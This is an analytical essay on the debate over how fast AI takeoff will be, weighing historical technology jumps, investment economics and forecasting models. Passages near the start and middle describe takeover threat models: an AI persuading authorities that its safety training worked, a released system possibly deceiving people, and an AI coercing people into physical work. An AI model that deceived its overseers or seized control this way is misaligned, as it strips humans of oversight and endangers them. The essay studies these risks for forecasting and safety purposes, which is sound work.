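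Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might take control before it speeds up economic growth. AI may be better at politics or war than at the many jobs that make up an economy. A system that costs $1 million a day is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford one as an adviser. To take control without defeating everyone, an AI might need only to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which plenty of respected people would already believe. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, or people might use AI persuasion so heavily that societies could no longer agree on what to do about the risk. He adds that European empires had conquered much of the world before global growth clearly sped up, though Christiano thinks growth in Europe was already unusual by then.

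Christiano still expects growth to come first. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano thinks AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better system existed. In the example above, if businesses took two years to adopt AI, faster growth would come a year before the point of no return. Neither man has good evidence about these delays, because no AI of the relevant kind has existed.

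The argument weakens Christiano's test of world output more than it weakens the claim about investment. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI passes the point of no return before growth speeds up, but weaker AI has already been extremely profitable and everyone is alarmed. Investment could therefore come before the point of no return, and faster growth after it. Kokotajlo also agreed with a reader that the share prices of AI companies would be a much better guide than world output, though still not a great one.

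### "No large profits yet, so not dangerous yet"

Kokotajlo worries that belief in a slow takeoff could lead a developer to release something it shouldn't. He describes an imaginary company, OpenSoft, that builds an AI far better than any before it. The AI is clearly valuable but still makes silly mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that it may already be deceiving people and may be able to take over. OpenSoft releases the system anyway, reasoning that the warning is very probably wrong because AI hasn't yet made massive profits or caused any smaller disasters.

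The safety researcher he was talking to found this quite likely and expected to side with OpenSoft in such a case, but for a different reason. If earlier tenfold increases in size had each made only a limited difference to general ability, the next one probably wouldn't produce an AI able to take over. This is a better argument than OpenSoft's because it is about what the AI can do. It still leaves some risk, and the researcher agreed that people would have to discuss how much to accept when the worst outcome is so bad.

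The argument that large profits must come before danger is too weak to justify releasing a new frontier system. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the argument, and that if it is wrong, each new system has a 5% chance of being able and willing to take over. One release then carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and ten carry a risk of about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the argument isn't certain enough to reduce the risk to zero.

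Tests of a particular AI system are much better evidence of whether it is dangerous than the size of the industry. Even after AI has become a big business, someone can always make the same mistake by saying that it earns only hundreds of billions and that the dangerous kind should earn trillions.

### Will AI automate ordinary work or AI research first?

If AI takes over AI research before ordinary jobs, its abilities could increase rapidly while most workplaces stay much the same. Large revenues and public alarm should both come early if it takes over ordinary jobs first.

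In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI companies stand to earn more from automating ordinary work than from automating research and development (R&D). They estimate that America's output per hour of work has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and that R&D accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment and other capital. Businesses also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

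They also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others needed things like laboratory work, specialised equipment or long projects with other people. By the time AI could do all of this, they say, it could already do a wide range of more routine jobs.

This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI. Most AI research happens on computers, and the people doing it are expensive, so companies have a strong reason to automate it early. AI developers also know this work better than any other. Researchers can check many ideas by running them, so an AI with occasional brilliant ideas could be useful even if most of its ideas failed. Even an activity that is a small part of the economy can determine who has the most powerful AI.

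Another reason Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion in AI research is that researchers need computing for their experiments as well as ideas. If only ideas mattered, Erdil and Barnett would consider runaway progress in software about as likely as not. But computing and ideas may be poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7.

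If the same figure applies to AI research, and ideas and computing are equally important at the start, ten times the research effort on the same computers produces only about 2.4 times as much progress. Even unlimited effort produces only about five times as much. There is no such ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or higher. Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide, so the calculation shows only that a strong bottleneck is possible.

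Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, but they predicted an economy that doubles every year or two. They had by then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so their interest in automating ordinary work is commercial as well as intellectual. Barnett, another co-founder, still cited "data and compute bottlenecks" in 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement.

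Other researchers expect AI research to be automated first. Cotra's 2026 forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, uses three milestones for the automation of any industry. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can keep the industry going without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when progress would be faster without people. No major industry has reached even the first milestone. Modern farms depend on machines, but the machines would produce nothing if all the farmers stopped work.

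Cotra thinks AI research will probably reach adequacy within a couple of years. She guesses parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that. The same milestones for producing AI, which includes making chips and running power stations, come later because that work requires robots and many physical skills. On this schedule, AI research could run without people before AI transforms most physical industries.

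AI companies' plans, even if they fail, also show that the companies aren't simply choosing the work with the largest market. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the companies' actual plan was to automate AI research first to go faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of its AI development to AI, although it adds that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

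AI could earn a lot of money from partial automation before it automates its own research, and it could automate that research before it spreads through the rest of the economy. The programming tools that speed up AI research are also products, and developers can sell them long before the tools can replace human researchers. By the time AI research was automated, investors would have seen the opportunity, but people waiting for mass unemployment or rapid growth would have seen very little sign of either.

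For this reason, Cotra wants AI companies to report whether they are making discoveries faster. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of one of her interviews, she considers faster discovery the ideal warning sign, though outsiders may not see it in time.

Physical industry may still limit what a hostile AI can do. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says that AI would seem to need to be self-sufficient before it could make humanity extinct, since somebody has to keep its computers running. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, but calls this a fairly late milestone. AI could seize control earlier, without first replacing human workers in the economy, if it could persuade or force enough people to do the physical work.

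## What do earlier technologies show?

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so both sides argue from older technologies. If Christiano is right, inventions that changed the world should usually have followed weaker versions that already made money, and sudden jumps in progress should have been rare in fields where many people were spending heavily.

### How often does technology jump?

The broadest data on this come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project that ran until 2020. Its researchers looked for sudden progress in 38 historical trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

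AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so it counts as a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" if it was at least ten years ahead and "large" if it was at least a hundred. A jump was "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for a researcher to judge that the new point departed from it.

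The researchers found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, but many came from sparse or noisy records. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and these appeared in 12 of the 38 trends studied, or 32%. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes all ten, including an Egyptian pyramid, a very long bridge, a ceramic superconductor and nuclear weapons. Four of the ten set speed records for crossing the Atlantic, so the list depends a lot on which trends the researchers happened to pick.

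AI Impacts (2019) also picked trends that looked likely to jump. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The 32% is therefore at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and found big jumps in 12. He assumed that AI Impacts' stricter standard would confirm a third of those, which would make the share 8%.

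None of this tests the investment argument directly, because AI Impacts didn't record how much people had spent before each jump or whether earlier versions had made a profit. One of Grace's open questions is whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them.

AI Impacts does offer indirect evidence, though. It separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 features had 73 substantial jumps between them, 32 of them large. The six performance measures had two substantial jumps, neither large. This fits Christiano's view, since people presumably work hardest on improving how well a product does its main job, but six trends are a very small sample.

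The steamship *Great Eastern* shows that a large jump in a technical feature may not bring profit. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of trend, but it lost money for years and apparently never filled its holds. The 400-year figure also depends on which trend one uses. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that acceleration puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead.

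AI Impacts' scale is also too coarse for AI. AlexNet, the program that made deep learning famous in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, so it didn't count as a jump. An overnight advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to the AI systems of 2025 wouldn't count either, because it would amount to only five years of progress.

### Aeroplanes

Yudkowsky likes the example of the Wright brothers because their earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. The brothers also beat a much better-funded rival to the crucial invention. They spent about $1,000 from their bicycle business, by the usual estimate, while Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department and failed to get his machine into the air.

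The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, and the first flights covered only hundreds of feet. Aircraft became important to armies about eleven years later, in the First World War. Historians often call the DC-3, which entered service in 1936, the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone. By then aviation was a large industry, and investors had had three decades to notice it. After the first flights, record speeds rose fairly steadily. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

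Steady progress in aircraft nevertheless produced a sudden jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner, and AI Impacts counts it as 351 years of progress at earlier rates. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster all along but lacked the range to cross. If the Wright Flyer had been able to cross at its top speed, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. Instead, Atlantic crossings gained 16 years of improvement in aircraft speed at once, when planes had the range.

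Governments had just spent huge sums on aircraft during a war, but that didn't prevent this jump. The investment did make the jump predictable, since anyone following the range of aircraft could have seen it coming. Grace says the same about intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane.

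An AI takeover could happen in the same way. If it requires several abilities together, each could improve smoothly in a crowded, profitable industry, and AI could still become capable of a takeover quite suddenly, when the last ability was good enough. People would have warning only if they knew which abilities to watch.

### Nuclear weapons

Christiano says nuclear weapons are the hardest case for his view. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that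 Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy is instead about the moment when a pile of uranium goes from inert to highly reactive.

The first nuclear bombs delivered no more explosive power per dollar than TNT. Each additional bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars and was equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 a ton. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, at least $20 billion, among the nine bombs America had built by 1946 gives $111,000 a ton. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence, partly because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

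In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares the cost of destroying cities instead. He uses an estimate that firebombing cost about $10,000 per death and assumes that a nuclear weapon killed about 100,000 people. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in the money of the time, which is also $10,000 per death when spread over the two bombs dropped on Japan. Nuclear weapons were therefore no cheaper than firebombing in 1945. By 1950 America had more than 100 bombs, and Christiano thinks they were about ten times as cost-effective as conventional bombing. By this reckoning, nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to become much more cost-effective than conventional bombing.

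Before the first atomic bomb, no weaker nuclear weapon had been worth its cost, so the bomb was not a case of ordinary technological improvement. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before the first one. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that scientists apparently discovered the possibility when the bomb was already worth building, which is why nobody had spent small amounts on it for years beforehand.

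In a 2021 discussion of the atomic bomb, Christiano said it was no coincidence that the country that built it was spending so much on weapons. He estimated that America accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending, but that the Manhattan Project made up only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending. This helps Yudkowsky's case more than Christiano's, because the decisive weapon came from a small part of a huge industry, and the money other countries spent on shells and aircraft didn't help them keep up.

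Christiano responds that physics made nuclear weapons a special case. There are only a few kinds of energy to exploit, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and the need for a chain reaction makes it hard to build a weaker, cheaper bomb. He thinks these are much stronger reasons to expect a jump than anyone has given for any other technology.

Readers of Christiano's post questioned his use of cost. One suggested measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead, since a single plane could now do what had taken a whole bombing campaign. Others doubted his guess that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. America had such a lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, and didn't dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs and slow planes to carry them. Another reader replied that America could have dominated but chose not to. As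 one reader pointed out, a developer can copy software as soon as it works, so AI might not need those extra years of production.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional Go player in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best in the world, in 2016. Yudkowsky argues that it added only a little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

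Christiano's final estimate was that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was "probably 10 years ahead" of the trend in Go programs. He first measured the trend in stones, the usual unit of handicap. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best were good amateurs. On that trend, AlphaZero was only five or six years early, so Christiano at first thought he was exaggerating. He then redid the calculation in Elo points, the units of the rating system that chess players use. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in roughly five years, which made AlphaZero 11 years early. He took off some time for better hardware and for the way games against itself inflate a program's rating.

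Yudkowsky worried that people had chosen a measure after the fact to make the result in Go look normal. Christiano answered that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014. But a graph isn't a forecast, and Yudkowsky didn't recall anyone in AI announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat top professionals.

Christiano's explanation is that almost nobody had invested in Go. Progress sped up when the work passed from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team. Chess is a useful comparison because people had put much more effort into it. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts once listed Go as a particularly important case to check, but the 38 trends it studied include chess and not Go.

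Progress was smooth in one game and jumpy in the other, which is consistent with the investment argument but only weak evidence for it. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he didn't know the history of board-game AI in much detail, so his claim that it fits his view was closer to a prediction than to an explanation after the event. But he added that he knew enough about it that he shouldn't get too much credit. Go also matters little to the economy. Earlier Go programs had no large market, and AlphaGo's victory had almost no direct effect on economic output.

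Yudkowsky also gives examples that involve more money, such as Bitcoin. He says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. But Bitcoin itself began as the small, early version. It was nearly worthless when it launched in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars, and anyone could have bought it while it was still small.

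### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky puts most weight on human evolution, because it is the only known case of general intelligence appearing. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone and outwitting one another, but with almost no further biological change, humans could build nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argues that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in a vast range of new fields at once. If evolution produced such a change, AI researchers could too.

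In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares two steps in evolution. The number of brain cells roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and nothing dramatic followed. It roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, and humans took over the world. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though he calls the comparison very forced.

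Christiano answers that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make their product ten times better.

AI Impacts' finding that features jump more than performance gives Christiano's answer some support. Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. But he calls the rest of the answer an argument from ignorance, because showing that evolution selected for other things doesn't show what the path to general intelligence looks like for people who are aiming at it. That path may still include a small change with enormous effects.

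Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how sudden humanity's rise was. Christiano says that brains were growing unusually fast millions of years ago and that culture was speeding up long before farming, so an observer could have seen something coming. Yudkowsky thinks this is hindsight. He says that someone watching 20,000 years ago would have seen hominids with hand axes, and that people would have laughed at a forecast of moon landings.

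The human case shows that a sudden gain in general ability is possible, but Christiano's answer is good enough that the case shouldn't settle the matter. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that criticises his answer, moved even its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Which comparison is the right one?

The main cases differ in ways that matter for the investment argument:

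| Case | Heavy investment beforehand? | Did weaker versions pay? | What jumped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | No | No | The ability to fly; large economic effects took decades |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | Yes, mostly military | Yes, as military aircraft | The speed of crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | In weapons generally, but not in nuclear ones | None existed | Power per kilogram at once; value for money within about four years |
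| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Very little | Hardly | Skill at Go, with little effect on the economy |
| Humans | Disputed: evolution may barely have favoured intelligence | Not applicable | Effect on the world |

Alexander calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with another comparison. There is no neutral way to choose between the comparisons, but we can ask what follows from each.

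If AI is an ordinary industry, history mostly supports Christiano's view. None of these cases is a well-funded commercial product that suddenly became far better at its main job. In the trends AI Impacts studied, the chance of a large robust jump averaged about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade, even though the researchers had picked trends that looked jumpy. This suggests that a jump in any single measure of AI is unlikely, but the risk is greater if AI has many separate abilities and a jump in just one would make it dangerous. With 50 independent abilities, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one jump in a decade is nearly 40%.

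If AI can improve itself, we can learn much less from these rates, because human researchers produced all of the technological trends. Alexander retells an argument that Yudkowsky made about computer chips, whose density used to double every year and a half. Researchers who thought a million times faster than we do would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If only thinking took time, they would double chip density every 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would slow that down a great deal, but there is no reason to expect the old rate to continue.

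Yudkowsky says he expects AGI to be different from earlier technologies. Christiano complained that this gave them no predictions to check before the end. But he agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way AlphaZero's skill at Go did, takeoff would be extremely fast. He doesn't expect that, because he thinks AI research won't be neglected the way Go was.

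## How much would be invested, and must profits come first?

Christiano expects AI research to stay crowded, which requires continued funding. The money can come from current earnings or from investors who expect earnings later. Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 which he had in mind, and Christiano's argument relies on both. Investors pay for each system before it earns anything, but the system must then earn back its cost quickly, which gives people a reason to pay for a bigger one.

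Whether the money comes from profits or from investors affects how much warning people get. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit, its profit triples every year, and it can spend only that profit. It needs a little over four years to afford a $100 billion project, and everyone can watch its sales grow during that time. If investors pay in advance, it can start the project at once with hardly any sales.

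The earnings don't have to come from AI either. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) attributes the vast majority of spending on AI infrastructure to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which all built large businesses outside AI first. Companies like these can pay for AI out of advertising or retail profits for years, so heavy spending on AI doesn't show that AI makes money.

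### What an investor has to believe

An investment is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *I*

where *I* is the outlay, *p* is the chance of success, and *V* is what the profits from success are worth today. Future profits count for less than present ones because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited. If profits of *Π* a year begin after *T* years and continue indefinitely, and investors require a return of *r* a year, then *V* = *Π* / (*r*(1 + *r*)^*T*).

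*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the world's workers are paid a total of around $50 trillion a year. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion now on AI that might take over much of their work in ten years. If it succeeds, it will earn a tenth of that $50 trillion, or $5 trillion, in profit each year. At a required return of 10%, success is worth $19.3 trillion today, so the investment is worth making if the chance of success is above about 5%, even if the company makes no profit from AI for the first ten years.

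The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value today of success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19.3 trillion | 5% |
| Success takes 20 years | $7.4 trillion | 13% |
| Investors require 20% a year | $4.0 trillion | 25% |
| Profit is $500 billion a year | $1.9 trillion | 52% |

Competition also raises the overall chance of success that investors must expect. If five companies each spend $1 trillion and only one can win the prize, each still needs a 5% chance of winning, so investors as a group must think there is about a 26% chance that one of them will.

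The formula ignores harm to other people. An investor who sees a 10% chance of enormous profits and a 5% chance of an AI takeover can still conclude that the investment is financially worthwhile, because the most they can lose on it is the money they put in.

### When investors take notice

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a draft released in 2023, forecasts a takeoff lasting about three years. In its model, investment rises in two phases. In the first, slower phase, spending grows at roughly its recent pace. Real spending on chip research, for example, grows about 5% a year. Even in this phase, Davidson guessed that the cost of the largest training runs (the computing jobs that produce new models) would rise from about $10 million for Google's PaLM model in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030.

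The second phase begins when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies "wake up" to the possibility that AI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations would probably convince them well before AI produced that much. He set the model to start this phase once AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them.

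After that, he expected manufacturing to limit growth more than willingness to pay. Chip factories take years to build, and countries in the Second World War mostly increased their munitions output by about 20–60% a year, even though many could convert existing factories. His central guesses, converted to ordinary yearly growth, were:

| | Growth per year after "wake up" | Where the growth stops |
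|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware worldwide | 25% | When the world spends 10% of its output a year on computing |
| Share of the world's computing used in the largest training run | 112% | At about a tenth of the world's computing |
| Spending on chip research | 19% | At 3% of world output |

Davidson called these estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He derived the ceiling on computing spending from wages, which make up about 60% of world output. If AI did the work of human brains, people might pay a similar share to rent the chips it runs on. He cut this to 10% to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before spending gets that high.

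On Davidson's estimates, the extra money would shorten takeoff. He guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At the growth rates in an earlier forecast by Cotra, developers would take 11 to 15 years to achieve that increase. Assuming computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace, Davidson's rates after "wake up" would cut this to about six years if the largest training run can increase its share of the world's computing a hundredfold, or about nine years if it can increase its share only tenfold.

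AI that helps with research shortens this further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years among simulations in which AGI arrives before 2100.

So investment can speed up or slow down a takeoff, depending on when it arrives. Davidson describes a scenario in which a company buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC and trains a model using 100 times as much computing as any before it. If that increase is enough to get from useful AI to AGI, which he considers possible, most of the takeoff happens in one training run. He points out that this can't happen if developers have already scaled up their training runs while AI was still weak, because they could no longer increase computing that much at once. Early investment therefore supports Christiano's case, but late investment could produce the sort of leap Yudkowsky expects.

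Davidson still thought large economic effects would probably come first. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity. He reasoned that $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, while an AI able to disempower humanity could probably do more than 60% of them. He called this estimate especially shaky.

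The main weakness of his approach is that he doesn't derive investment from expected profit. He assumes that once people see what AI could do, they spend as fast as they can. He acknowledges that AI companies might struggle to capture the value they create, and so fail to raise much more money even after everyone has noticed AI's potential.

### How much should the world spend?

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), contains the same kind of loop between AI progress and investment as Davidson's, but it calculates the best level of investment from the expected benefits instead of assuming one.

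Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment, trying to make people's consumption over time worth as much as possible. The planner can't expand computing overnight, because faster expansion is more expensive.

Potlogea and Ho report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is roughly what the world invests in everything, including houses and roads, and about 65 times the $381 billion of capital expenditure that Wachter and Wachter count that year for the five companies they cover.

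The planner spends so much because delay is expensive. If AI could eventually do all the work that people are now paid $50 trillion a year to do, having it six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion.

Potlogea and Ho tried two changes that might explain why real investors spend less. Companies often can't profit from discoveries their rivals copy, so the first change made the planner undervalue research. This barely affected the investment for 2025. The second, added to the first, made the planner unsure how far automation could go, with a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Investment then fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

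Potlogea and Ho suggested several other explanations. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will soon be cheap enough to do physical work. They may also dislike risks they can't quantify, copy one another, or assume that the future will resemble the past. The model may also be wrong in ways investors can see. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason, but they took the result as some evidence that, leaving aside any harm AI might do, the world was investing too little in it.

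That evidence is weak. The same model predicted that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. Golub, who reviewed the model, notes that its solution isn't meant to represent what a market would do. The model's planner doesn't have to borrow, compete or persuade anyone, and it counts benefits to everybody, not just those a company could charge for. *GATE* therefore shows that enormous spending before any profit could make sense for the world as a whole, but not that a company could raise the money.

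### What current spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead take the spending as given and ask what would make it worthwhile. In their model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require, so the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. For the five companies' likely spending in 2027 to be worthwhile, productivity in the AI sector must have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

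Companies may also build for improvements that haven't happened yet. If there is a chance *p* that productivity will jump by another factor of 2.7 next year, the best amount of equipment is larger by a factor of

[(1 − *p*) + *p* × 2.7^(1 − *α*)]^(1/(1 − *α*))

where *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of equipment. If *α* is a third and *p* is a half, this comes to about 1.8. The company should build nearly 80% more than it can use profitably today. If the jump doesn't come, it has far too many data centres, even though building them was a sensible bet.

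In their main calculations, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years. Depending on what happens, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to America's total economic growth by 2030. Even the lowest figure is much more than many economists expect from AI, but it is far below a takeoff. Companies can therefore justify their current spending without believing that AI will soon do everything.

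This reasoning assumes that managers are spending to maximise profit and that their expectations are roughly right, but some may be spending mainly because their rivals are. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its 2027 spending figure is the researchers' own estimate because none of the companies had given a formal forecast. It shows what would have to be true for the spending to pay off, but that isn't evidence that it will.

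### Will investors act in time?

Investors act on their own estimate of the chance of success, which may be far from the real chance. Yudkowsky gave the example of the stock market reacting late to Evergrande's troubles.

The earlier $1 trillion example shows why a delay could matter so much. Suppose the real chance of success is 20%, but investors think it is 4%. To them, the project is worth only about $770 billion, so nobody funds it. If a good demonstration then raises their estimate to 6%, the project seems worth almost $1.2 trillion, and all the money arrives at once. Real investors disagree, so some would pay earlier and the change would be less abrupt, but a small change in opinion can still produce a large change in spending.

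Events since 2023 count somewhat against this objection. Davidson's central guess was that investors would recognize AI's value around 2034. AI spending in 2025 and 2026 already looks more like his second phase than his first, so investors moved almost a decade sooner than he expected. They may still have missed the value of methods nobody has tried, which is much harder to notice than the value of chatbots that millions of people use.

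After the 2021 debate, Kokotajlo argued that it is hard to believe both in a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, and in AGI within about ten years. If takeoff is slow and AGI arrives in 2030, the world economy should be doubling in 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. He saw no sign of such growth coming. And if AI could become extremely powerful with no new ideas and less than ten million times as much computing, people should already have been investing far more. So either AGI is further away or the industry isn't an efficient market, meaning one where prices reflect everything people could know.

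According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that AGI within ten years was unlikely. He mostly concluded that a slow takeoff was unlikely.

The growth part of his argument has become stronger with time. If the world economy grows about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it has to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years. A one-year doubling in 2029 would therefore probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

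The funding required depends on how much more computing AI needs. A training run a thousand times as large as PaLM's would have cost about $10 billion at 2022 prices, which several companies could have paid. If that was enough to build something worth trillions, they missed a huge opportunity. A run ten million times as large would have cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year, so the lack of funding for one was not a missed opportunity.

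Even in the $10 billion case, investors might have behaved reasonably, because nobody knew that the money would be enough. Investors can use all the available information and still miss a discovery. But Christiano's argument requires them to fund the earlier stages of AI in time, so it fails if they don't, however reasonable their decision.

### How long can developers spend ahead of revenue?

A developer that loses money can keep going as long as others will cover the losses. Suppose it has $20 billion in revenue and $40 billion in costs, and its costs double every year. If revenue triples every year, it loses $20 billion this year and $20 billion next year, then makes a profit in the third. Investors have to provide $40 billion. If revenue only doubles, the losses double too, and after five years they total $620 billion and are still growing. The first year's figures are the same in both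 cases, so investors are betting on how fast revenue will grow.

In 2025, critics of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, argued that the money would run out. One projection put OpenAI's research and development spending at $183 billion in 2028, while venture capitalists worldwide invested only $155 billion in enterprise software in 2024. The critics thought that investors ultimately cared about profit, and that getting close to AGI wouldn't attract more money to a company still losing billions.

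Others replied that AI companies were losing money mainly because they spent so much on research. If progress slowed, they could cut that spending, and if they all cut it together, none would fall behind. One critic wasn't sure this would be enough for OpenAI, which also had to share revenue with Microsoft and would owe interest on its debts.

The comparison with venture capital turned out to be a poor guide, because much richer companies paid for most of the data centres. The five companies Wachter and Wachter examine expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026 alone. But Wachter and Wachter warn that these companies "risk bankruptcy" unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. Their model assumes that financing adjusts without difficulty, so it can't be used to estimate how long lenders will wait for profits.

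*The Economics of AI Scale*, by the large asset manager PIMCO, considers whether American businesses would pay the AI industry $1.2 trillion a year, which gives an idea of what customers would have to pay. If businesses did so only to save on wages, workers' share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points. It fell by about five between 2000 and 2010, when much of American manufacturing moved abroad. A change of that size is possible, but it took ten years last time, and lenders may not want to wait that long.

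If investors lost patience, AI would probably improve much more slowly. At Davidson's rates after "wake up", the effective compute in the largest training run grows about 4.6-fold a year while spending is rising quickly. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing and better software would still increase it about 1.75-fold a year. Closing the 10,000-fold gap would then take about 16 years instead of about six, or longer if research budgets shrank as well. Developers would also have to concentrate on products customers would pay for immediately, such as customer service agents, instead of AI that does AI research.

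A crash would nevertheless make the investment argument less reassuring. The data centres would still exist, and their owners would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. One estimate from the 2025 discussion was that owners would keep the machines running until prices fell below 20–30% of what they needed to recover their costs. At those prices, a small team with a new idea could buy three to five times as much computing for the same money. With fewer well-funded rivals working on AI, that team would also be more likely to get far ahead before anyone else noticed.

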